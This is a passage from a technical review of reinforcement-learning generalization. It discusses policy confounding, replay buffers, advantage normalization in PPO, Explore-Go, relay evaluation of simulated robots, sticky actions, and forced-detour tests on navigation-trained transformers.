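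That proportion would keep falling in a longer run. Weltevrede and colleagues saw signs of this in their 2023 experiments with four connected rooms. They trained a DQN agent for a million steps and reduced its exploration over the first 500,000. Once exploration had died out, the agent's return from new starting situations began to decline. They attribute the decline to the shrinking share of varied experience among the samples.

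Another agent sampled evenly across the distinct state-action pairs in its buffer, so a pair that occurred once counted as much as one that occurred ten thousand times. This agent kept improving and did better than the ordinary one on everything except training performance. The agent therefore needs to train often on unusual experience, and a large buffer alone doesn't guarantee that. But sampling evenly across pairs works only if states recur exactly. For a robot with a camera, almost every stored image is unique, so the method would amount to ordinary sampling.

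Varied data early in training may also protect the agent against narrow data later. Weltevrede and colleagues took networks from finished agents, froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, and replaced everything after them with a single new layer. They trained the new layer on data from agents that already followed their best routes. The rebuilt agents quickly recovered their original performance, both in training and from new starting situations, and those whose frozen layers came from longer exploration still generalized better. Agents did not recover as quickly when only the convolutional layers were frozen. These results suggest that narrow data does less damage if the layers that learned from varied data stop changing. Freezing those layers partway through PPO's training would be simple to try in the T-maze.

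### Adding random actions

An agent with a small buffer can instead keep producing unusual experience by continuing to take random actions. When Suau and colleagues trained DQN with the small buffer again but let its share of random actions fall only to 10%, it could still solve the altered T-maze.

PPO has no direct setting for how often the agent acts at random. Its exploration depends on an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The environment therefore supplied the noise by replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. With this noise, PPO's return in the altered T-maze no longer fell after the agent had settled on a policy. Noise also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

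Suau and colleagues say only that random noise can fail to remove the correlation. Counting the mistakes that each maze requires explains this more fully. The estimates below assume that the agent otherwise follows its usual route and has four moves in the T-maze and Diversion, and that Key2Door has its 2025 layout.

| Maze | What has to go wrong before the ignored variable matters | How often this happens with 20% noise | Did noise protect PPO? |
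|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | One move down from the top row | About 1 episode in 4 | Yes |
| Frozen T-Maze | One move in the wrong direction at the start | About 1 episode in 20 | Yes |
| Key2Door | Four more moves right than left before the agent gets the key | About once in 6,600 episodes | No |

In Key2Door, half of the random replacement moves are correct by chance, so 20% noise makes a well-trained agent go wrong 10% of the time. At that error rate, the earlier calculation gave one keyless visit to the door in 6,600 episodes. The agent started farther from the door in the 2024 layout, which should make keyless visits even rarer. For DQN with 10% random actions, the same calculation gives one visit in about 130,000 episodes.

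A large buffer avoids this problem because it still holds the early keyless visits. Raising the noise to 40% would produce a keyless visit about once in 273 episodes, but the agent would make a wrong move one time in five.

That much noise can change which policy is best. Suau and colleagues refer to the cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, where the penalty is 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff, and the shortest route runs along the edge. If 10% of moves are random and a quarter of those lead over the edge, the agent loses an extra 2.5 points on average for each step beside the cliff. A longer path farther from the edge then scores higher.

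An agent that trains with this noise learns to keep its distance, and so takes a needless detour if the noise later disappears. DQN's random exploratory actions don't have this effect on its targets, because the maximum in the target assumes that the agent will choose its best action next, but noise in the environment affects both algorithms. Random actions can also be dangerous on a real machine. For cases where exploration is too risky, Suau and colleagues suggest varying the environment in a simulator.

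### How advantages change the weight of each sample

PPO and REINFORCE are *policy-gradient* methods. They sample actions and adjust the policy to make each sampled action more or less likely, in proportion to a weight. One possible weight is the Q-value, written Q^π(s, a) if the agent follows policy π after taking action a. The *value* of a state is the average of its Q-values under the policy:

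V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a), summing over all actions a

In symbols, the advantage is

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

An action's advantage is positive if the action is better than the policy's average in that state. Researchers usually subtract the state's value from the return because this makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Suau argues that subtracting the value also reduces policy confounding.

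Suau's argument concerns an agent whose state representation Φ omits part of the state. If the agent in Key2Door keeps only its location, its value estimate in cell 6 averages over having and not having the key, weighted by how often the policy produces each case. The Q-value in his definition still depends on the full state, because algorithms usually estimate it at least partly from the rewards the agent later collects, and those depend on whether it has the key.

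Let p be the probability of a particular state-action pair given Φ(s), written P^π(s, a | Φ(s)) in full. Let Q̃ be the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs that share the same Φ(s), weighted by their probabilities. Suau's Theorem 1 states that

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The proof takes two lines. The value estimate averages over every pair that shares Φ(s), including the pair in question, so

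V(Φ(s)) = pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives the theorem. The factor 1 − p shrinks as the policy concentrates on one pair, so the most common experience gets less weight.

Suau's table of values for cell 6 lets us check this. Suppose the agent picks the best action half the time. It then has the key on 83.2% of its visits to cell 6 and moves right on half of those, so p = 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416. The Q-value of moving right with the key is 1. Three other pairs look the same to an agent that sees only its location:

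| Pair | Probability | Q-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, left | 0.416 | 0.662 | 0.275 |
| No key, left | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| No key, right | 0.084 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to about 0.279. Dividing by the total probability of these pairs, 0.584, gives Q̃ ≈ 0.477. The advantage is therefore

(1 − 0.416)(1 − 0.477) ≈ 0.305

which is the published figure.

When the agent picks the best action 90% of the time, it almost always has the key in cell 6, so p is about 0.9. Moving right with the key still has a Q-value of 1, and the main alternative is now to move left with the key, which has a Q-value of 0.950. The formula gives roughly 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Suau's table has 0.006, and the difference probably comes from rounding.

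| Chance of the best action | Q-value, right with key | Advantage, right with key | Advantage, right without key | Advantage, left without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.305 | −0.695 | −0.657 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.118 | −0.882 | −0.608 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.040 | −0.960 | −0.456 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.015 | −0.985 | −0.321 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | −0.994 | −0.235 |

### Why smaller weights help the agent keep the key

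Suau says that the advantage reduces the weight of common experience and increases the weight of rare but informative experience. In this example, the reduction is much larger than the increase. The advantage of moving right with the key shrinks about fiftyfold from the top of the table to the bottom. The penalty for moving right without the key grows by less than half, which can't make up for the move becoming about 11,000 times rarer.

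The entries for moving left without the key fit Suau's account less well. Left is the correct move, since the agent needs the key, but its advantage is negative throughout. The value estimate doesn't account for the missing key, so it is close to the full reward, and even the best action falls short of it. A single sample of the agent correctly turning back therefore makes turning back less likely. The error disappears on average, because moving right without the key has a much more negative advantage. But an agent that almost never reaches cell 6 without the key has few samples to average over.

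The main benefit may thus be that familiar samples stop pushing the network around. Suppose the agent is in cell 6 with the key and moves right with probability 0.9. In a simple policy with one adjustable preference for moving right, the update from a sample is its weight multiplied by 0.1 if the agent moved right, and by −0.9 if it moved left. Without rounding the advantages to Suau's published figures, the updates are:

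| Sampled action | Share of samples | Update with Q-values | Update with advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +0.100 | +0.0005 |
| Left | 0.1 | −0.855 | +0.0405 |
| Weighted average | | +0.0045 | +0.0045 |

Training on Q-values and training on advantages give the same update on average, as the theory requires. But PPO divides its data into small batches of 32 steps, each with only about four visits to cell 6. The chance that the agent moves right on all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. When it does, training on Q-values pushes it toward moving right 200 times as hard as training on advantages. Some of that push carries over to the case without the key because the two cases share weights. Suau connects this to earlier research on *committal behavior*, in which overly aggressive updates can lock an agent into a poor policy.

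Suau's experiments fit this account. In the altered mazes, PPO agents trained on advantages did well and those trained on Q-values did poorly. REINFORCE gave similar results.

### Why PPO failed in 2024 although it used advantages

The PPO agents in the 2024 experiments also trained on advantages, and they still lost the ability to leave their route. Suau's hypothesis is that a further step cancelled the benefit. Most implementations of PPO *normalize* the advantages in each batch before they update the network. They subtract the batch's mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ:

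Â = (A − μ) / σ

Suppose a batch contains ten visits to cell 6 with the key. The agent moves right nine times, with an advantage of 0.006 each time, and left once, with an advantage of −0.044. The mean advantage is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015. After normalization, each move right has a weight of about 0.33, more than 50 times its original size, which reverses most of the reduction described by the theorem.

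Suau tested the hypothesis by training PPO with and without advantage normalization. In Key2Door, the agents trained with normalization did poorly in the altered environment. This comparison is better evidence than the contrast between the two papers, because they also differ in the learning rate, the step penalty and what the agent observes.

Normalization divides every advantage in a batch by the same number. This doesn't change their relative spacing, so a rare keyless sample would still stand out, but it removes the reduction in weight when the whole batch is routine. Since normalization does so much harm, this reduction seems to matter more than the extra weight on rare cases.

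Normalization has two side effects that could contribute. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes the updates larger, much as a higher learning rate would. It also weakens the entropy bonus relative to the reward, because the bonus keeps its original size.

Without normalization, we estimate that the entropy bonus would keep a skilled agent moving left about 2% of the time in cell 6 with the key. Moving left there lowers its return by about 0.04, counting two step penalties and the discount, and Suau gives the bonus a coefficient of 0.01. For a choice between two actions, the bonus balances this loss when the natural logarithm of the odds against moving left is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. With normalization, the agent would almost never move left.

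Several routes in the T-maze are equally short, so even a weak bonus could keep an agent from settling on one. This might explain why Suau's advantage agent kept using a variety of routes there. The bonus is a less likely explanation in Key2Door, where 20% noise had failed to protect PPO. Repeating the comparison without the bonus, and at several learning rates, would separate these effects.

### Larger batches help in two of the three mazes

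If the trouble with Q-values is that small batches contain only familiar samples, larger batches should help. Suau found that larger batches improved the Q-value agents' returns in the altered versions of Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

He does not explain the exception, though he warns that some environments may need much larger batches. In Key2Door, a skilled agent makes one keyless visit in 6,600 episodes, or about one in 60,000 steps, and PPO collects only 128 steps at a time. Moderately larger batches therefore can't have helped by including such visits late in training. They may have helped by including more of the agent's ordinary mistakes, such as moving left with the key, which offset the push toward moving right. Larger batches also mean fewer updates in the same number of training steps, so the habit may have had less time to form.

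In the T-maze, an agent with two separate paths loses nothing by ignoring the signal, so the average update doesn't move it back toward using the signal. A larger batch only makes the estimate of that average more accurate, and training on advantages doesn't change the average either.

Suau's Theorem 1 relies on Q-values that come at least partly from actual returns. If the algorithm learned them entirely with a network that also ignored the key, they would have the same error as the value estimate, and the theorem would no longer hold in its current form. His analysis covers only discrete states and actions, and he draws no conclusions about environments more complex than the three mazes.

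### Starting episodes from more places

Noise rarely helps if the agent has to make several mistakes in a row, because the trained policy keeps correcting them. *Explore-Go* proposes a training method, also called Explore-Go, that keeps the policy from interfering. Each training episode has two phases:

1. A separate exploration policy, which ignores the task's rewards, controls the agent for k steps. The method draws k at random between 0 and a chosen maximum K.
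2. The agent's own policy takes over and treats its current position as the start of the episode. Only the steps from this point on go into its training data.

PPO can use this data because its current policy produced all of it. The method changes only where the episodes start.

Suppose that, in the 2025 layout of Key2Door, the exploration policy moves at random for 0 to 8 steps (K = 8), with each length equally likely. The agent's own policy would then take over in cell 6 without the key in about 1 episode in 50, compared with 1 such visit in 6,600 episodes under 20% noise. Late in training, the agent would also be skilled enough to fetch the key and return, which it could rarely do early in training.

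*Explore-Go* tests the method on a different problem. In a small cross-shaped grid, the agent has to reach the centre from one of four starting positions, each with its own background colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone identifies the correct action. An agent that learns this rule has no basis for choosing an action when the colour is new. From other starting positions, the correct action varies under the same colour, so the rule fails.

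The experimenters set K to 8 and used random moves for exploration. In 100 runs with different seeds, ordinary PPO learned the four training tasks but did not consistently perform well with new colours. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly, reached a similar training return and did significantly better with the new colours.

On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, Explore-Go appeared to improve test performance in three games and reduce it slightly in two, with no significant difference in the other eleven. The experiment used five seeds, 200 training levels per game, and up to 200 exploration steps at the start of an episode. A separate PPO agent, rewarded for finding unfamiliar observations, did the exploring. Weltevrede and his co-authors suspect that it explored poorly. In the three games where performance appeared to improve, other objects move by themselves,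 so the situation changes even if the agent hardly moves.

### Varied experience also needs accurate targets

In a 2024 follow-up, Weltevrede and colleagues used a stronger exploration method, Explore-Go, and examined why some kinds of exploration help more than others. The agents trained on 200 variations of a four-room grid like the one in the 2023 experiments and were tested on 200 others that they could not have reached during training. With 20 seeds per method, Explore-Go improved test performance for both DQN and PPO, although PPO's training performance was worse.

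The Explore-Go agents improved on the ordinary ones even though they learned from less data. The comparisons count exploration steps toward the total, but the agent never trains on those steps. However, PPO needed a second agent to explore, which adds computation.

The DQN experiments also included agents that explored throughout training. One method ran several copies of the agent in parallel, each with a different level of exploration. These agents covered more of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agents but did worse in the tests. Raising DQN's exploration level gave a similar result. In both cases, the agents' Q-values were further from the optimal values, which Weltevrede and colleagues could calculate because the grid is small.

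Exploration can lead to inaccurate values in DQN because each target depends on the network's own estimates. Suppose one random action takes the agent into an unfamiliar room and another takes it out again. The target for the first action depends on the highest Q-value in the room, but the agent may never have tried the action with that value. The estimate could be badly wrong, and the error carries over into the target. With Explore-Go, the agent follows its own policy from the room until the episode ends, so the rewards can correct the estimate.

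Weltevrede and colleagues also added a small share of random steps to an ordinary DQN agent's replay buffer. Test performance improved slightly even though the Q-values became less accurate, so varied data can help even when some targets are wrong. They acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

These experiments test agents on unfamiliar colours, levels and floor plans. None of them forces a detour in a familiar floor plan, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an agent can leave its usual route. The most relevant is the cross-shaped grid, where the agent's best routes create a correlation between colour and action, and training from other positions removes it.

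Explore-Go would also need a change to work in the Frozen T-Maze. The method clears the agent's memory at the end of the exploration phase, as if the episode had just begun. This did no harm in the follow-up's test, where a recurrent agent had to find a green vest in a three-dimensional labyrinth. Explore-Go left the agent's training performance about the same and significantly improved its performance on unseen variations. In the T-maze, however, the colour signal appears only in the starting cell, so clearing the memory would erase the information the agent needs to choose a goal. Keeping the observations from the exploration phase would solve this, and the agent would then often be on the upper path after a purple signal.

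## Other ways to put an agent off its usual path

Explore-Go uses a separate policy to move the agent somewhere new before each training episode. A tester can do much the same with a trained agent, then give it control and observe what it does. The original rules apply from then on, so the test avoids Witty and colleagues' objection that a new transition function makes a new task. The tester also doesn't need a hypothesis about which variable the agent has stopped using, whereas the ice and the diversion sign each target one variable.

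Most of these designs are older than the forced-route test. The table also includes sticky actions and new obstacles, which affect the whole episode instead of only its start. As before, a state is reachable if some policy could lead to it in the original environment.

| Design | Change | Reachable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | The agent makes some random moves, then resumes its own policy | Yes | Reward after it resumes |
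| Human start | The agent takes over partway through a person's game | Yes | Reward after it takes over |
| Agent swap or relay | The agent takes over partway through another trained agent's episode | Yes | Reward, or how often a robot falls |
| Edited state | The tester alters one feature before the episode starts | Often not | Reward for the episode |
| Sticky actions | The environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action | Yes | Reward for the episode |
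| New obstacle | Something blocks the learned route | The way around is, the obstacle isn't | Reward, or whether the agent reaches the goal |

### Handing over control in the middle of a game

Witty and colleagues tried the first four designs in 2018 on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player runs along a grid of tracks. The player earns reward the first time it crosses each segment of track, and the game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The enemies follow a fixed timetable and nothing is random, so an agent that always plays the same way always sees the same game. The agents were DQNs with several later improvements.

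In the random-action test, an agent played normally for a while, made 10 or 20 random moves and then carried on. In the human-start test, four people played 30 games each, and the agents took over from them. In the agent-swap test, the agents took over from other DQNs that had different network sizes or had explored more during training. The handover came after 100, 200 or up to 900 steps.

Random moves are easy to add, but many of them don't test anything. Suppose a tester makes an agent take ten random moves from its usual starting cell in the 2025 version of Key2Door. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 121 leave the agent in cell 4 or 6 without the key, where a habitual agent would walk on to the door. In the rest, the agent has picked up the key, is still next to it, or has already ended the episode. The habit would therefore cause a failure in only about 12% of trials, and an average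 over all trials could easily hide it. Scoring trials with and without the key separately would reveal it.

People and other agents reach places that random moves rarely do. Witty and colleagues note that a person may play for novelty or entertainment instead of points, which leads to unusual situations. Other agents are easier to get in large numbers than people, but swapping between two agents that play alike tests very little. A related 2026 test by Conrad and colleagues used interrupted drone flights.

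After a handover, the player's position, the enemies and the filled segments may all differ from what the agent is used to, so it's hard to tell which of these differences contributed to a failure. Witty and colleagues therefore built their own copy of the game, in which they could change one thing at a time. They removed enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a segment, filled in segments, or moved the player's starting position.

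In one example, filling in a single segment before the game began brought the player slightly closer to finishing the level, yet the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. Normal play could not produce this starting state, because a player can fill a segment only by crossing it, and by then the rest of the game has changed too. The agent had seen many filled segments, but never one on an otherwise untouched board.

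Across the experiments, filling segments and moving the starting position hurt performance the most. Agents mostly stood still and often lost without crossing one segment. Benchmark agents trained under these two conditions earned 77% and 90% of the ordinary score, so the changed games were not too hard in themselves. The result is strong evidence that the agents were brittle, but weaker evidence that they had lost an ability, because they could not have practiced in exactly these states under any policy.

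Two of the training results resemble what Suau and colleagues later found in their mazes. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random moves earned nearly twice as much reward from human starts and on the edited boards. Agents saved before their training reward had levelled off coped slightly better with the changes than fully trained ones, though Witty and colleagues call this gain minimal.

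### Sticky actions and memorized sequences

An agent can do well in a deterministic game without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and what followed, then replays the best one, occasionally taking a random action to search for something better. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

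Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* to defeat such programs. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new choice with probability ς and repeats the previous action:

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

Here, a is the agent's new choice, and Aₜ is the action that takes effect. The paper sets ς to 0.25, so a memorized sequence that changes action ten times runs exactly on schedule with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay at the next step.

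With sticky actions, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's stayed at about 680. In the other three games, the Brute scored lower than DQN even without sticky actions.

These scores come from the end of training, and each program earned its score under the same conditions it trained in. They therefore show that memorizing is a poor strategy in a sticky game, but not whether an agent that learned in the deterministic game would cope if its actions became sticky. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015) that tested this directly. Agents that had memorized the deterministic games did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Training with some randomness made agents hold up better, but they scored lower in the original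 games.

The alternatives to sticky actions have other weaknesses. Letting the game run for a random number of steps before the agent starts has no effect in Freeway. Human starts change the beginning of an episode, but the rest stays deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. Scores from different human starts are also hard to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win all 21 points. Random actions throughout the game can push the agent off a ledge in Q*bert, whereas with sticky actions the agent can cancel a risky move before it goes too far.

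Sticky actions only produce situations that are possible in the original game, since the agent could have chosen to repeat the action itself. This makes them a good test for an agent that relies on a clock, like the one in Watch the Time. But they would not reveal the habit in the Frozen T-Maze. An agent that only moves up and right after a green signal has no downward move to repeat, so sticky actions can never move it to the lower path.

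Sticky actions soon became a standard training condition as well as a test. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, switched them on by default. They typically lowered the scores of two agents, DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher.

### Relay evaluation of simulated robots

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, carried out agent swaps on a much larger scale. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four simulated robots and four kinds of training algorithm. The robots were Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each agent took over from every other agent that controlled the same kind of robot:

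1. The first agent, called the stranger, completes 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The experimenters keep the 100 with the highest returns.
2. They draw five states from each of these episodes, all early enough to leave at least 500 steps.
3. They start the test agent in each state and let it control the robot for 500 steps.
4. The test agent fails if the simulator stops the episode early, usually because the robot has fallen.

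Lan and colleagues want to test agents only from *controllable* states, from which a good agent should be able to continue. They count a state as controllable if it lies on a high-return trajectory that continues for at least L more steps, with L set to 500. The robot may be in an odd posture in such a state, but at least one policy reached that state and kept going.

They also measured how often the strangers themselves failed from these states. This *reference* failure rate is a control, because a high rate would mean that the states were difficult for any agent. The next table compares it with the failure rate when an agent took over from another trained with the same algorithm. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy method that rewards the agent for varying its actions.

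| Robot | SAC, reference | SAC, after a stranger | PPO, reference | PPO, after a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.78% | 26.9% | 0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.37% | 32.6% | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.63% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Every agent also served as a stranger, so the reference column shows how the same agents did from states they had produced themselves. From those states, the PPO agents could nearly always keep the Humanoid upright, but they usually fell when started from states that other PPO agents had produced. In Ant, no combination of algorithms failed more than about 10% of the time. Lan and colleagues attribute this to Ant's four legs, which make it hard to tip over.

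Failure rates vary widely around these averages. For SAC in Humanoid, the standard deviation is 33.9 percentage points, almost as large as the mean. The failure rate also depends on which strangers are used. When Lan and colleagues took strangers from a pool of SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings, the SAC test agents failed only 16.6% of the time. They suspect that some of these strangers ran more slowly, which made it easier for the test agents to take over. Two laboratories can therefore compare their relay failure rates only if they use the same strangers.

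A strict definition of falling doesn't explain the failures. In a separate check, Lan and colleagues let the SAC agents continue after the simulator would normally have stopped them. In 30.6% of the Humanoid trials, the agents still earned less than 500 points over the next 500 steps, compared with about 2,800 normally.

A relay can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, whereas a forced route checks one suspected habit. It also resembles a practical situation, as in Lan and colleagues' example of a self-driving system that has to take over from a human driver with the car in almost any position.

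### Training from the agent's own old trajectories

Lan and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by starting some training episodes from states reached by other trained agents. When they used only one other agent, SAC's failure rate in Humanoid when taking over from unfamiliar SAC agents rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to the one it trained with. With 16 other agents, the rate fell to 13.2%, but this meant training 17 agents to get one.

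Their second method, *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* (STA), uses only the agent's own past:

1. During training, the method stores states from which the agent went on to collect a high reward over the next 50 steps.
2. For about nine episodes in ten, it draws a few stored states at random and starts from the one with the lowest estimated Q-value. The agent once did well there, but now its estimate of what it can achieve is low.
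3. The agent plays for 100 steps from that state and learns from them as usual.
4. The remaining episodes start in the normal way.

Lan and colleagues applied STA to SAC in every environment except Ant. Against SAC strangers, the failure rate fell from 38.0% to 5.8% in Humanoid, from 26.9% to 7.3% in Walker2d, and from 32.6% to 9.8% in Hopper. The agents used no extra training steps, and their ordinary returns were as good or slightly better. The choice of starting state mattered a great deal in Humanoid, where the failure rate was 19.7% when the method picked a stored state at random instead of comparing five.

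STA needs a simulator that can return the robot to any earlier state, which isn't possible with a real robot. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a loosely related idea to language-model agents by having them learn from their own attempts as well as from demonstrations.

### Habit or lack of experience?

Suau and colleagues call the relay failures a simple form of policy confounding. They argue that because these simulators are deterministic, an agent with a fixed policy can memorize the best action for each state it passes through. It may rely on features unrelated to the task and overfit to unnatural postures. Lan and colleagues did see SAC agents balance the Humanoid by fixing its upper body in a posture that differed between agents. When one agent took over from another, it first had to bring the robot back to its own posture without falling, and most failures came within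 100 steps.

But an agent could also fail because it had never been in such a posture and never learned to recover from it. The relay states are possible in the original environment, since the stranger reached them from the usual start, but nobody has shown that the test agent was likely to encounter them during training. Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six trained Humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

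Experiments with larger replay buffers give some evidence against forgetting as the main cause. In Suau and colleagues' mazes, DQN kept its ability to leave its route when the buffer held the whole training run. Lan and colleagues enlarged SAC's buffer from one million steps to all three million, but the failure rate against SAC strangers fell only to 34.1% in Humanoid and rose to 41.3% in Walker2d. The comparison isn't decisive, because a larger buffer can help only if the agent has visited the right states. Random movement soon takes a maze agent to every cell, but it mostly makes a Humanoid fall over.

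The agents' value estimates also suggest that the strangers' states were unfamiliar to them. A PPO agent that ignores the signal in the T-maze should predict its usual reward on the lower path after a green signal, because it can't tell that situation from a familiar one. In Humanoid, by contrast, the SAC agents' average Q-value was 590 in their own states, 305 in SAC strangers' states from which they went on to succeed, and 103 in those from which they fell. The value network evidently distinguished between these states, but SAC's policy is a separate network and might still have ignored information that the value network used.

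Witty and colleagues found a similar pattern in Amidar when they compared activity in the network's last layer with its activity during training. Agents did worst in the states where this activity was furthest from any seen in training. Witty and colleagues note that a network could instead fail by treating meaningfully different states as the same, as policy confounding predicts, but the distances they measured suggest the opposite. The Amidar agents still overestimated their future reward in all the off-policy and edited states, so overestimation alone doesn't prove that a network treats two different states as the same.

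It is harder to tell whether STA succeeded by widening the agents' experience or by improving their ability to generalize. Even the agent's stored states left large parts of the map that the strangers reached uncovered, and Lan and colleagues conclude that STA made the agents more general. The agents may have needed practice in recovering from many postures more than experience of each particular one. Such practice is still experience, but of a broader kind than visiting the exact test states. STA would also do little to correct the T-maze habit, because it starts from states with low Q-values, and a habitual agent would wrongly assign a high value to the lower path after green.

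A relay between two versions of the same agent could help to show whether it fails from a stranger's states because it has lost an ability or because it lacks experience of them. The experimenter would save the agent partway through training and use this earlier version as the stranger. The later version would then start from states that the agent certainly visited and once handled well. If the later version falls where the earlier one stays upright, it has lost an ability. If it copes with the earlier version's states but not with those of other agents, lack of experience is the better explanation.

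*RAD* (2025) includes the opposite experiment, in which agents start where they certainly lack experience. The agents learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The experimenters removed every trajectory that entered the bottom-right region of the environment, then started the agents there, so a failure in that region can't be due to forgetting. In another test, they started agents in states from data that a random policy had collected. *RAD*'s method, which retrieves promising states from the recordings and steers toward them, earned much higher returns than the other methods tested in Hopper and Walker2d, but did worse than an older method called MOPO in HalfCheetah.

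### A new obstacle on the learned route

An obstacle such as the blocked corridor, unlike a relay, leaves the agent to find another route by itself, so it tests whether the agent has a second solution.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, ran such a test on a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. They compared SAC with TD3, which learns a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. SAC belongs to the family of *maximum-entropy* methods, which maximize

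E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ))]

where H is the policy's entropy, so the second term is an entropy bonus like PPO's, and α is its weight. TD3 learned to push the puck along one route, while SAC used many. When the experimenters put an obstacle in the way, the TD3 policy almost always hit it and the SAC policy often got past.

An agent can pass this test without reacting to the obstacle. If it chooses at random among several routes and some of them miss the obstacle, it will sometimes succeed even if it doesn't notice the change. But a second experiment showed that random variation alone is not enough. The agent had to cross an area with penalized regions near the start, and Eysenbach and Levine then added an L-shaped obstacle further on. The maximum-entropy policy kept to a narrow path near the penalized regions and varied its route later, which often took it around the obstacle. The standard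 policy always hit the obstacle. Adding noise to its actions could get it past, but also sent it into the penalized regions.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that maximum-entropy training protects against some changes in the dynamics, and that a more varied policy tolerates larger changes. The guarantee applies when the agent trains on a modified, more pessimistic reward. In this guarantee, the size of a change depends on how much less likely the change makes transitions that were likely in training. A solid wall makes some of those transitions impossible, so the size is infinite wherever the agent might run into the wall. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover solid obstacles, and the support for using the method there comes from the experiments.

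Another version of the pushing task moved the puck once, after 20 steps, and changed nothing else. This test is closer to a relay, because the agent has to continue from an unexpected position under the original rules. All the policies did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained with the largest α handled larger shifts.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train an agent to keep several solutions to a task. Their method, SMERL, gives the policy an extra input z, which is drawn at the start of each episode and selects one way of doing the task. A second network predicts z from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a bonus for making z easy to predict, but only while its return is within ε of the best possible. This bonus leads the agent to take different routes for different values of z. When the environment is altered, such as by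 an obstacle, a force on one of the robot's joints or a motor failure, the agent tries different values of z for one episode each and keeps the one that earned the highest return.

The theory behind SMERL covers an altered environment if that environment's best policy loses no more than ε of return when run in the training environment and produces the same trajectories in both. These conditions make precise the idea that the alternative route was already available in the training environment. The office meets both conditions if ε is at least 0.06, the difference in return between its two routes. The icy T-maze fails the second condition because its best policy uses the ice to slide across, which the original maze doesn't allow.

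The trial episodes also make SMERL's test easier than a forced route in one respect, because the agent can find out which solution works before committing to one. An agent with two good solutions could still fail on the ice, which moves it from one solution to the other halfway through. Each solution might be a habit that works only when the agent follows it from beginning to end.

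## Forced detours for sequence models and language-model agents

A model can also learn routes from text, as lists of directions, and a tester can force a detour by replacing a direction the model has just produced. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as a line of text with the origin, the destination, every turn as a compass direction, and an end marker. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next item in these lines without ever showing them a map.

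Each model learned from one of three sets of rides:

- *Shortest paths* (2.9 million rides) connect the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi trips by the shortest route.
- *Noisy shortest paths* (31 million) do the same after random delays, meant to imitate traffic, have lengthened the streets.
- *Random walks* (91 million) start at a random intersection and take every turn at random. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

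In the test, a model received an origin and a destination that it had not seen together in training, and chose its most probable turn at each step. With a fixed probability, the experimenters replaced that turn and let the model continue. A *random detour* substituted any legal turn, and an *adversarial detour* substituted the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The experimenters always left a way to reach the destination within the 100-move limit. The table gives the percentage of valid rides at each detour rate.

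| Training rides | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

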